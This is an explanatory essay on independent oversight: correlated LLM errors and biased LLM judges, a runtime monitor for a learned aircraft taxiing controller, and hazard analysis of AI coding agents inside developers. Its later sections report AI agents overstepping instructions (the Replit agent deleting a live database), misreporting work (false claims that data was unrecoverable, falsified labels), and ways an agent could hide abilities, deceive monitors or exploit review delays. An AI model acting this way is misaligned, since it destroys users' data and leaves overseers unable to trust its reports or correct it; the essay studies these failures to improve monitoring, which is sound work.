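A comparator misses an error only when both versions give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of language models do this, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair, they looked only at the questions both models got wrong.

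| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer had no announced connection, yet they chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong. A buyer who used one to check the other would have missed almost all of these shared errors.

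More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a different measure of similarity. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this trend. If the key is wrong, accurate models that agree on the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

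The number of errors a comparison misses depends on both these percentages and how often both models are wrong. Suppose two models are both wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those. Comparing them misses errors on 6% of all questions. If two better models are both wrong on only 2% of questions but give the same wrong answer to 80% of those, comparing them misses errors on 1.6% of all questions, even though their errors are more alike.

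### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers or monitor its actions, because people are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the judging model's own answers as the answer key. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it has made the same mistake. They underestimated stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

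Earlier research had already found that language models favour their own output. Some public rankings therefore leave the judge out of the list of models it scores. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough. They needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they are unrelated. Their measure is

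κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. For example, two models that are each right on half of a set of four-option questions would agree on a third of them by chance. If they actually agree on 60%, κ is 0.4. The full measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to every option.

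Nine AI judges marked written answers from 39 models to the same set of difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. More accurate models might have deserved higher scores and also been more similar to the judges, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score remained positive for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65.

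In one case, the judge was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. It marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the researchers could check the answers against a key, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

A judge that has to rely on its own knowledge will accept a mistake that it would have made itself. These results can therefore occur even if the judge does not recognise a related model's answer or prefer its style. Hiding the name of the model that wrote the answer would not stop the judge from accepting the mistake. Giving the judge a verified answer, or the results of running a program, would add information that comes from neither model.

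Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure a judge's errors separately for each model it grades. The judge's chance of missing a mistake depends on which model made the mistake, so one overall accuracy figure is not enough. A developer who replaces the model under review with a newer one therefore has to measure the judge's errors again, even if the judge has not changed.

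## A runtime monitor for a learned aircraft taxiing controller

Majority voting works well only if most of the programs are right on most inputs, including the difficult ones. Engineers can avoid this requirement with *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor decides whether a complex program or a simple, verified one controls the machine. This approach suits neural networks, which learn from examples, because nobody can yet verify a large network to the standard that aviation requires. In 2020, engineers at Collins Aerospace demonstrated it on a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. The network is the component here, and the monitoring system is its supervisor.

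### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes Sha's *Simplex architecture* as a way of switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The system gains the features of the high-performance controller while keeping the safety of the simpler, high-assurance one.

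Sorting a list shows why the complex program does not need to be verified. Suppose a fast new program sorts a list. A short checker then checks whether the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the check fails, or the program takes too long, a slow but proven program sorts the original list. The final list is correct as long as the checker and the slow program work, even if the new program is faulty.

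Foo, in a summary also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, reports Sha's finding that dividing development effort among several versions can make a system either more or less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a program's failure rate is inversely proportional to the effort spent on it, and that versions fail independently. If a team could build one program with a 10% chance of failing during a mission, each of three versions built with a third of the effort would have a 27% chance, and a majority vote among them would fail 18% of the time. If the single program had only a 1% chance of failing, the majority vote would fail about 0.26% of the time. Sha concluded that a simple and reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity.

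### The switching rule

A sorting program can discard a bad result and start again, but an aircraft that has left the runway cannot. The monitor therefore has to act before anything has gone wrong. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from an international standards organisation, sets out how it should do so:

1. An *input manager* checks incoming data, for example by rejecting a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees, and passes on only data that the other verified parts can trust.
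2. A *safety monitor* compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex program's output, or both with a trigger threshold. The threshold lies inside the limits that the aircraft must never cross.
3. If the aircraft or the output passes the threshold, the monitor selects a backup, called a *recovery function*, and a switch sends the backup's commands to the aircraft.
4. The monitor may return control to the complex program once its behaviour is acceptable again.

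If the aircraft crosses the outer limits anyway, the runtime assurance system has failed. The threshold must therefore leave the backup enough room to work. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express this condition mathematically. Let h(x) be zero or more whenever an aircraft in state x is within its limits, and let φ(θ, x) be the state that the backup would bring it to after θ seconds. There must also be some set of states in which the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, such as standing still on the runway. Let h_b(x) be zero or more in those states. Then

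h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), the smallest value of h(φ(θ, x)) for θ between 0 and T }.

If h_I(x) is zero or more, the backup could take over now, stay within the limits for T seconds and finish in one of the safe states. The monitor has to switch to the backup before h_I becomes negative. Calculating h_I requires a model of the aircraft and its current state, but no knowledge of how the complex program works.

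The US Air Force already uses this kind of system to stop F-16 fighters flying into the ground. Here the unverified controller is the pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness in a hard turn. When the system predicts a collision, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot when the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

### A threshold for a taxiing aircraft

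Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots) and veers towards the runway edge at an angle of 15 degrees. The sensors, computer and brakes together take 1 second to respond, and the brakes then slow the aircraft at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 10 metres during the delay and 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres while braking, or 35 metres in total. If it continues in a straight line, it moves 35 × sin 15° = 9.1 metres closer to the edge. With another 2 metres to allow for errors in the position estimate, the monitor has to command a stop while the outer wheels are still 11.1 metres from the edge.

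| Speed | Delay | Stopping distance | Movement towards the edge | Trigger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1 s | 35 m | 9.1 m | 11.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 2 s | 45 m | 11.6 m | 13.6 m |
| 5 m/s | 1 s | 11.25 m | 2.9 m | 4.9 m |

Halving the speed reduces the trigger distance by more than half, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

A fixed threshold of 11.1 metres could work on a runway 45 metres wide. If the outer wheels are 3 metres from the aircraft's centreline, they are 19.5 metres from the edge when the aircraft is in the middle. On a taxiway 23 metres wide they are only 8.5 metres from the edge, so with the same threshold the monitor would stop even a perfectly centred aircraft. To avoid this, the monitor could use the measured angle instead of assuming 15 degrees. An aircraft drifting at 2 degrees needs a trigger distance of only 3.2 metres. ASTM allows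 thresholds that vary like this, but warns that they can be imprecise and may need an added safety margin.

### The network and its monitors

Collins Aerospace says the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The company's partners included Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, and the US defence research agency DARPA helped fund the work. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a Boeing network for the same task, called TaxiNet. It receives images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline (the *cross-track error*) and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller can use these estimates to steer.

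Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) distinguishes this kind of functional objective from the safety objective of not going off the side of the runway. On the 45-metre runway in the example above, an aircraft could be more than 8 metres off the centreline before the monitor had to stop it. The monitor can therefore allow poor steering and intervene only when the aircraft is in danger of leaving the runway.

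In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) explains why the network needs a monitor. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, calls for evidence that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers usually trace the code to the requirements and check that their tests exercise all of it. But a network's behaviour comes from its training, so engineers cannot trace its code to requirements, and a few tests can exercise all the code without revealing how the network will respond to an unfamiliar image.

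Cofer's team used four monitors, three of which estimated the cross-track error.

| Monitor | What it measures | What it shares with the network | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Sideways movement, by adding up GPS velocity over time | No sensor, but the computer-vision monitor resets its position | First choice |
| Computer vision | The centreline's position, using conventional edge and pattern detection | Apparently the same camera | If GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
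| Inertial | Sideways movement, calculated from measured accelerations | No sensor, but it starts from a GPS or computer-vision estimate | If neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Whether the network's input resembles its training data | The network's own input | To decide whether the network can recover after an intervention |

The computer-vision monitor does not use the network's training, so it should not repeat mistakes that come from unrepresentative training images. However, it depends on the same painted line as the network. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* lists faded or hidden centreline markings as one possible cause of an aircraft straying too far. If misleading markings caused errors in both the network and the computer-vision monitor, the reset could pass the error to the GPS monitor and then to the inertial one, so that all three monitors'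 estimates agreed but were wrong. A GPS receiver accurate enough to locate the aircraft on a runway map without help from the camera would remove this dependence.

A *monitor selector* continually chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. A *contingency manager* then issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. The backup only slows or stops the aircraft, so it does not have to steer better than the network. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. The proofs cover the decision logic but cannot guarantee that the position estimates are accurate.

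### What the demonstrations found

To test the system, the team deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and then used it to guide the aircraft at 16:00. They trained another only on afternoon images and used it at noon. Light and shadows change during the day, so neither network's training covered the conditions in its test.

Cofer reports that the monitoring system intervened to maintain safety in both cases. With the second network, it issued SLOW and HALT commands based on the predicted cross-track error. These results support the main claim for runtime assurance, since the monitors caught a faulty network without any information about its fault.

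But they are demonstrations, with no figures for how often the monitors missed a danger or stopped the aircraft unnecessarily. All the deliberate faults were also in the network. A dirty lens or a misleading line on the runway would have tested whether the monitors still worked when the same problem affected both the network and the computer-vision monitor.

### Keeping the monitor's data trustworthy

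Cofer lists four things a monitor can check: a network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs, and the state of the aircraft. The first three can show that the network's inputs differ from its training data or that its outputs are inconsistent, but a network can be wrong without either sign. Checking the aircraft's state avoids this problem, provided the monitor has an accurate estimate of that state.

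ASTM responds by allowing only checked data into the monitor and the backup. The input manager can compare independent measurements with each other and with known models of how the aircraft moves. It must also report the quality of its data, including accuracy and delay, so that the monitor can take that quality into account.

Small errors in acceleration accumulate quickly in the inertial monitor. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds and 8 metres after 40. After 40 seconds, the monitor would need a trigger distance of 9.2 metres for an aircraft drifting at 2 degrees on the 23-metre taxiway, and it would have to stop the aircraft even in the middle of the taxiway.

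When no other sensor is available, designers can try to make the network's own estimate more trustworthy. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates features in a camera image and gives an uncertainty for each one. The system also adapts a test from GPS receivers, which use signals from more satellites than they need and check whether the measurements are consistent. The test can detect one badly placed feature because its position is inconsistent with the others. However, if the network shifts all the features in a way that matches a different aircraft position, they will still be consistent, so the test adds less protection than a separate sensor would.

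### Avoiding unnecessary interventions

A monitor that stopped the aircraft at every small deviation would keep it on the runway but make the network useless. It could also create a danger, because an aircraft stopped on a runway may be in the way of another that is landing. Cofer's team therefore aimed to minimise unnecessary stops.

The SLOW command shortens the stopping distance, so the monitor can wait longer before ordering a halt. Meanwhile, the network may receive clearer images and the monitor's estimate may become more certain.

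ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold to achieve it. They should also prevent *chattering*, which is rapid switching between the complex program and the backup. One way is to use two thresholds. For example, the monitor could switch to the backup when the aircraft is 11 metres from the edge and switch back only when it is at least 13 metres away.

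Singletary and colleagues avoid abrupt switching. Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's commands with the backup's, using a number λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the pilot's commands pass through unchanged, and at 1 the backup has full control. λ rises gradually as the aircraft approaches a limit.

Guardrails was tested on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights. It kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, acceleration and location, even when the pilot tried to break them. Fourteen successes alone could not rule out a failure rate of nearly one in five. The case for Guardrails therefore rests largely on its mathematical guarantee, which assumes that the model of the aircraft is accurate.

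### Tasks without a simple safety rule

Taxiing is a favourable case for runtime assurance because the rule is simple and stopping is usually safe. Cofer asked whether designers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. If they cannot, they are left with another complex program to verify.

Collision avoidance is harder in the air, since an aircraft cannot stop to let another pass. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system in which a neural network and a conventional backup each plan an escape route. The monitor predicts the other aircraft's path, compares it with both plans and selects one of them. Tests of the system included a deliberately defective network and a moving storm. Checking the rule "stay well clear" requires assumptions about what the other pilot will do, although the rule itself is easy to understand.

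Designers can also analyse a small network directly. Cofer and two colleagues examined Boeing's collision-avoidance network with a verification program. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Cofer considers such analysis practical for networks with a few numerical inputs, but not yet for the large networks that process images.

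The decision to abandon a take-off is more difficult still. Stopping is safer at low speed and more dangerous after V1, so neither stopping nor continuing can serve as a backup throughout the take-off run. ASTM deals with such problems by requiring designers to identify the conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe, and to use runtime assurance only in those conditions. If the monitor needs GPS and the backup needs dry pavement, for example, the aircraft may use the network only on dry pavement with GPS reception. This keeps the safety claim valid but can exclude the conditions in which a learned controller would be most useful.

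### Current guidance and recent trials

The 2021 edition of the ASTM standard remains in ASTM's catalogue. It is intended mainly for unmanned aircraft, though it may also apply to parts of crewed ones. According to the standard, regulators had no accepted formal guidance at the time for certifying commercial drones that contained such complex programs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since published a concept paper on machine learning. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* reports that the concept paper includes an experimental automatic taxiing system from a joint project with Boeing.

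In 2025 Boeing tested automatic taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA airfield in California. Warwick writes in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the system is based on machine learning and that the tests were part of Boeing's work with EASA. Boeing (2025) states that pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft, as they do with an autopilot in flight.

Learned controllers have also flown on the X-62. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. Test pilots aboard the X-62 can disengage an AI agent, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion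 AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

A parallel programme that month put another company's autonomous agent on the X-62 and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within set limits. These tests come closer to runtime assurance of a learned controller than the Guardrails flights, in which the system supervised a human. Kohler does not report how often the rules intervened or whether any intervention was unnecessary. A trial would be more informative if it used a deliberately defective agent, as the taxiing demonstrations did, and also introduced faults into the sensors that the safety rules depend on.

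## Hazard analysis of an AI coding agent inside its developer

The monitors in the taxiing demonstration could measure how far the aircraft had strayed from the centreline. There is no comparable single measurement for a coding agent working on an AI developer's own software. A few changed lines may repair a fault or remove a security check, and somebody has to read them to find out which.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA and two related methods to look for hazards when an AI coding agent works inside the company that developed it. The agent is the component, and engineers and safety staff supervise it. *Loss of control* here means that people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI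 using STPA* (2025) had already applied STPA to a similar agent, and dealt with leaks of sensitive code.

Carlucci and colleagues analysed an imaginary developer, which they pieced together from documents published by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from recent laws in California and the European Union. They assumed that this developer already monitors its agents, restricts what they can do and has people review their code, and asked which hazards would remain.

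### Who controls what

The control structure has four levels. From top to bottom, they are a safety and security team, a software engineer, the AI agent and the codebase, which is the company's shared program code.

| Controller | Commands | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security team | Stop the agent, or replace its output with a more trusted model's | Stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output |
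| Software engineer | Stop the agent, instruct it by chat, or change its permissions | Leaves the agent with more access than its task needs |
| AI agent | Write code, or run commands on the company's computers | Goes on writing code after the engineer has told it to stop |

The agent is both a controller of the codebase and a process that the engineer controls. Much of what the engineer learns about a change therefore comes from the agent that made it.

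The safety team gets its information from logs of the agent's sessions, which contain its reasoning text, the commands it ran and their results. The record of commands is better evidence than the agent's description of them, as long as the agent can't alter the logging. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that its internal agents can inspect the code of their safeguards and might try to modify it.

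### A stop command that comes too late

Before the safety team can stop a misbehaving agent, an AI monitor has to read the record of the session, and a second AI system has to filter and summarise what the monitor flagged. A small group of people then reads some of the summaries and passes serious cases to the safety team, which decides what to do.

Carlucci and colleagues highlight two reasons why the stop command might come too late. The warning may sit in a queue or get lost on its way to the safety team. Or the team may recognise the danger but have to follow a slow decision procedure. They also note that routine data may bury the warning, and that automated systems may already have picked up the harmful code.

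OpenAI reported a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an interaction and its review. Anthropic has said that one of its models often works on a task for hours or a whole day. Suppose the agent runs a harmful command halfway through a session, review begins 30 minutes after the session ends, and the safety team then needs an hour to decide.

| Length of session | Wait for the session to end | Wait for review | Decision | Total delay |
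|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 5 hours 30 minutes |

For the 10-minute session, a faster procedure would shorten the delay most, but for the 8-hour session the company would have to monitor the agent while it works. In both cases review begins after the session ends, so a stop command can prevent only later actions, and somebody has to find and undo the harm from that session.

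Delay also affects the decision to *merge* a change (add it to the shared codebase). The monitor gives each session a risk score, but the score may arrive after a reviewer has approved the change, or even after the merge.

One of the safety constraints in the analysis would require the company to slow the agent or hold back its output until oversight catches up. For code, this could mean blocking each merge until the score arrives, delaying each change by perhaps half an hour. Commands take effect immediately, so the company has to check them before they run. Some developers use AI classifiers to block risky actions in the most autonomous kinds of work, but according to the account Carlucci and colleagues compiled, nobody had evaluated those classifiers against the developer's own list of the ways an agent could cause serious harm.

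OpenAI has since changed part of its monitoring. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access, then added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. IT Brief UK reports that the new system can pause a session if the model appears to be getting round an instruction or safety boundary. Such a monitor can act before the session ends, but it still has to detect the danger before the harmful action takes effect.

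### Reviewing code together with the agent's explanation

When the agent finishes a task, the engineer submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a set of changes. The request contains the new code and the agent's explanation of it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads the explanation before or alongside the code tends to check whether the code does what the agent claims, instead of independently judging what the code does. They think even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would do this.

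Suppose an agent deletes a permission check and explains that it was redundant because another part of the program already performs it. A reviewer who reads this explanation first may look at that other part, find the check and approve the change. A reviewer who starts from the code is more likely to ask what else calls the changed function, and may find a route that bypasses the remaining check. The agent may not have intended to deceive the reviewer, since it may have missed that route too.

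A change can also appear to have passed more independent checks than it has. The engineer may already have endorsed it based on the agent's explanation, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its developers often approve some code changes and simple commands automatically. An AI reviewer then compares the code with its stated purpose and passes its findings to the human reviewer. The engineer and both reviewers have all seen the agent's explanation. The AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the agent, since both are language models.

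If the explanation were removed altogether, reviewers could not notice a mismatch between the stated purpose of a change and its actual effect, which is a useful warning sign. It might be better for reviewers to read the code and write down what it does before opening the explanation. This would take longer, and Carlucci and colleagues did not measure how much the explanation distorts reviewers' judgement, so it is hard to say whether the extra time would be worthwhile.

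### Tests and documents written by the agent

The agent reads the existing codebase before starting a new task, and its finished work is added to that codebase. Over several months, the agent produces a growing share of the tests, documentation and examples that people use to recognise normal code. A systematic mistake by the agent can then end up in the tests meant to catch it.

Suppose an agent wrongly believes that login tokens never need to expire. It writes code that accepts old tokens, a test confirming that an old token works, and a document describing this as the intended behaviour. A later agent reads the document and applies the same rule elsewhere. If an engineer then adds an expiry check, the test fails, making the correct change look faulty.

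Carlucci and colleagues address this with a constraint that the company must establish and maintain its tests and monitoring tools independently of the system they evaluate. Using another company's agent to write the tests might not be enough, because when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 programming experiment with coding agents, agents from different companies made the same geometry mistake. A person could use the requirements to write the expected test results before the agent starts work, at least for the parts of the codebase that matter most to security.

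### Safeguards that weaken together

The findings about explanations and agent-written tests come from the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM). Analysts using FRAM describe the activities in a system and ask how ordinary variation in several of them could combine to cause harm, even if nothing has failed. In this analysis, the same managers and safety staff set the rules that four activities depend on: the engineer's use of the agent, the agent's work, the merging of code, and monitoring.

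Those rules can loosen gradually. Managers grant exceptions to permissions, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of changes grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and handle fewer false alarms.

Deterioration in the checks can greatly increase the number of undetected faults. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of faults, so 1 fault in 1,000 gets past all three. If one check deteriorates until it misses 30%, 3 in 1,000 get through. If all three deteriorate to 30%, 27 in 1,000 get through.

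A new model can cause a sudden gap in monitoring instead of a gradual one, because staff tuned the monitors to the old model's behaviour and the new one may behave differently from its first day. This is most likely if employees receive the model before the company has finished testing it or updated the monitors.

### Controllers missing from published frameworks

Developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they intend to manage their most capable models. Carlucci and colleagues combined these with other company documents and laws into one description, then searched it for gaps using Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for examining a system's design before all the details exist. They listed 21 relationships between a controller and what it controls, and found about 50 points where the description might be incomplete or inconsistent.

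The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring, code review and restrictions on access. They were much less detailed about who sets the rules and who can change them. Four tasks had no named person or team:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model can reach
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and preparing quarterly summaries of them
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
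- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, requires the risk assessments, summaries and incident reports.

Another four controllers enforce rules that nobody in particular is responsible for writing: the access controls, the list of commands an agent may run, the automated security tests, and the *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which the agent works. If the rules become too permissive, each controller can enforce them perfectly and still allow something dangerous.

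Carlucci and colleagues also report that the frameworks name someone who can expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Their list of control relationships weakens this claim, because it includes the power of the executive in charge of safety to restrict deployment as well as authorise it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training on its latest models in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, so somebody there evidently had the authority to order it. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a company may have assigned a task to someone without saying so publicly.

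The missing feedback may matter more. For five of the 21 relationships, including both of the safety executive's deployment decisions, the documents did not specify how the decision-maker learns what is happening. If the executive hears about a model's behaviour only from the team that wants to release it, a clear job title will not make the decision independent.

### Looking for causes in each part of the loop

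An analyst applying STPA to another AI system has to think of causes specific to AI, and may overlook some. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for finding these causes. The prompts cover each part of a control loop in which people supervise a system that contains AI.

| Part of the loop | Example of a cause to consider |
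|---|---|
| Controller's decision rules | The organisation depends on the AI too heavily to switch it off |
| Controller's process model | Staff think the AI is less capable than it is, because it hid its abilities during testing |
| Controlled process | The AI obeys commands only when they do not conflict with its own goals |
| Sensors | The AI supplies false or incomplete information about its behaviour |
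| Actuators, which carry out commands | The AI manipulates the login system so that it can treat a real command as an impostor's |

The worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag plans for bombings. Human supervisors check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the agent's flags with information about bomb threats from other sources.

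An agent that can predict which conversations the supervisors will sample could behave correctly only on those. It could also alter the text of a conversation so that its decision looks right. The agency could prevent both by choosing the sample at random after the agent has recorded its decisions, and by taking the original messages directly from the messaging company. But bomb plots are rare. If 1 unflagged conversation in 100,000 concerned a bomb plot, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including one.

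Other sources of information mostly reveal the rare cases that matter. Suppose they uncover 20 plots in the monitored chats, and the agent had flagged 18 of them. The agent's estimated miss rate is 10%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The true rate is likely to be higher than the estimate if the plots that other sources find easily are also easy for the agent to find.

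The comparison can also mislead the supervisors if the agent has read the same reports. In the example, the agent has access to news and other national intelligence data, so it might flag a conversation only because an informant had already reported the plot. The supervisors should therefore count only flags that the agent raised before it had access to the other information.

Barrett and colleagues describe their prompts as preliminary. They left out hostile people, the regulators and managers above the immediate supervisors, and systems with several interacting AI agents. They report that the prompts were straightforward to use, but they tested their own list on an example they had invented.

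### How much the analysis can establish

Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents and had no operational data. They identified what could go wrong in a developer organised as they describe, but did not claim that any of it has happened at a particular company. For the same reason, they did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity. This limitation affects FRAM most because its users normally observe how people actually work, which can differ a good deal from the official description.

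As with any STPA, the results also depend on the analysts, and others could draw a different control structure from the same documents. Fillingham worked on both papers, so their similarities are weak evidence that separate teams would reach the same conclusions. Neither team compared its findings with those of experienced software engineers working without STPA. Many engineers already know that reviewers can be too trusting and that programmers should not be the only people to test their own code.

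Language models helped with all three analyses. For STPA, one model generated about 250 loss scenarios and a separate instance grouped them into 35 general types. The researchers checked the individual scenarios, but this doesn't reveal which scenarios are missing. A language model that overlooks a certain kind of mistake in code may also fail to list it as a hazard. Carlucci and colleagues therefore treat the scenarios as candidates, not as a complete list.

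FRAM also assumes that people and machines are trying to do their jobs, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to escape monitoring. The problems with explanations, tests and delays could all occur without such intent, but a deceptive agent might exploit them. For instance, it could write a persuasive explanation for a harmful change, or act early in a long session, when review is hours away.

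### Evidence from inside a developer

A developer could check most of these findings with records it already keeps or with fairly simple experiments. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking, for example, the time from an alert to an intervention, the volume of agent-written code compared with reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Planting the faults listed in the table below would be another test.

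| Finding | Evidence to collect | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring comes too late | Times when sessions ended, risk scores arrived and code merged | Scores almost always arrive before the merge |
| The explanation influences reviewers | Planted faults, reviewed with and without the agent's explanation | Reviewers find the same share either way |
| Agent-written tests repeat the agent's mistakes | Known agent mistakes, run against tests by agents and by people | Both sets of tests catch the same share |
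| Safeguards weaken together | A year of records on exceptions, alert thresholds and reviewers' workload | They stay stable or change in different directions |
| Nobody is responsible for a task | Internal job descriptions and records of decisions | Every task has an owner who receives adequate feedback |

If reviewers found 80% of the planted faults without the explanation and 65% with it, the experiment on explanations would need roughly 140 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Reviewers should not know which changes contain planted faults, and the developer would have to remove the faults before they reached a live system.

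Outsiders have seen some of this information. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it used non-public information about internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

FRAM leaves out deliberate evasion, but a developer can test for it by instructing an agent to sabotage a pull request and checking whether the monitors and reviewers notice. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers already test their monitors this way. Testing the whole process, from the agent's first command to the merge, would also show whether anyone noticed in time to stop the sabotage.

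## A model's stated reasoning as evidence of its behaviour

A coding agent's session log includes its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer or action. The agent also sends messages to the user about its work. Developers use both to supervise the model, often by having a second model check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But both are self-reports, so they can reveal only faults that change what the model writes.

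### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of an online community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data.

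In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him he could not recover the data by rolling back to an earlier version because every version was gone. He later found that the rollback worked. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. In either case, he would have lost the data if he had believed the agent. The stored versions did not depend on what the agent said about them, so he could test its claim by trying to restore one.

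Most of these details come from Lemkin alone. Masad announced improvements to the rollback system and automatic separation of live and development databases. The separation is the stronger remedy because it limits the damage the agent can do, whatever the agent reports.

Developers now test for false reports like this one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the company's newest model on coding tasks chosen to provoke false claims, such as that the agent has finished or checked its work. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made such claims four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to report this ten times as often as Astra did.

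Asking an agent follow-up questions about its work is a weak check on what it did. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction.

### Four kinds of evidence

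A supervisor can use four kinds of evidence about what a model did, and they differ in how independent they are of the model.

| Evidence | What it shares with the model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account of its work | The model writes it | Whatever the model got wrong or left out |
| Chain of thought | The model writes it | Reasoning that the model did without writing it down |
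| Activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs | They are part of the model, but it does not write them for a reader | Patterns that nobody has learned to recognise |
| File changes, network logs and test runs | Nothing, if the agent cannot alter them or decide what they cover | Why the agent acted as it did |

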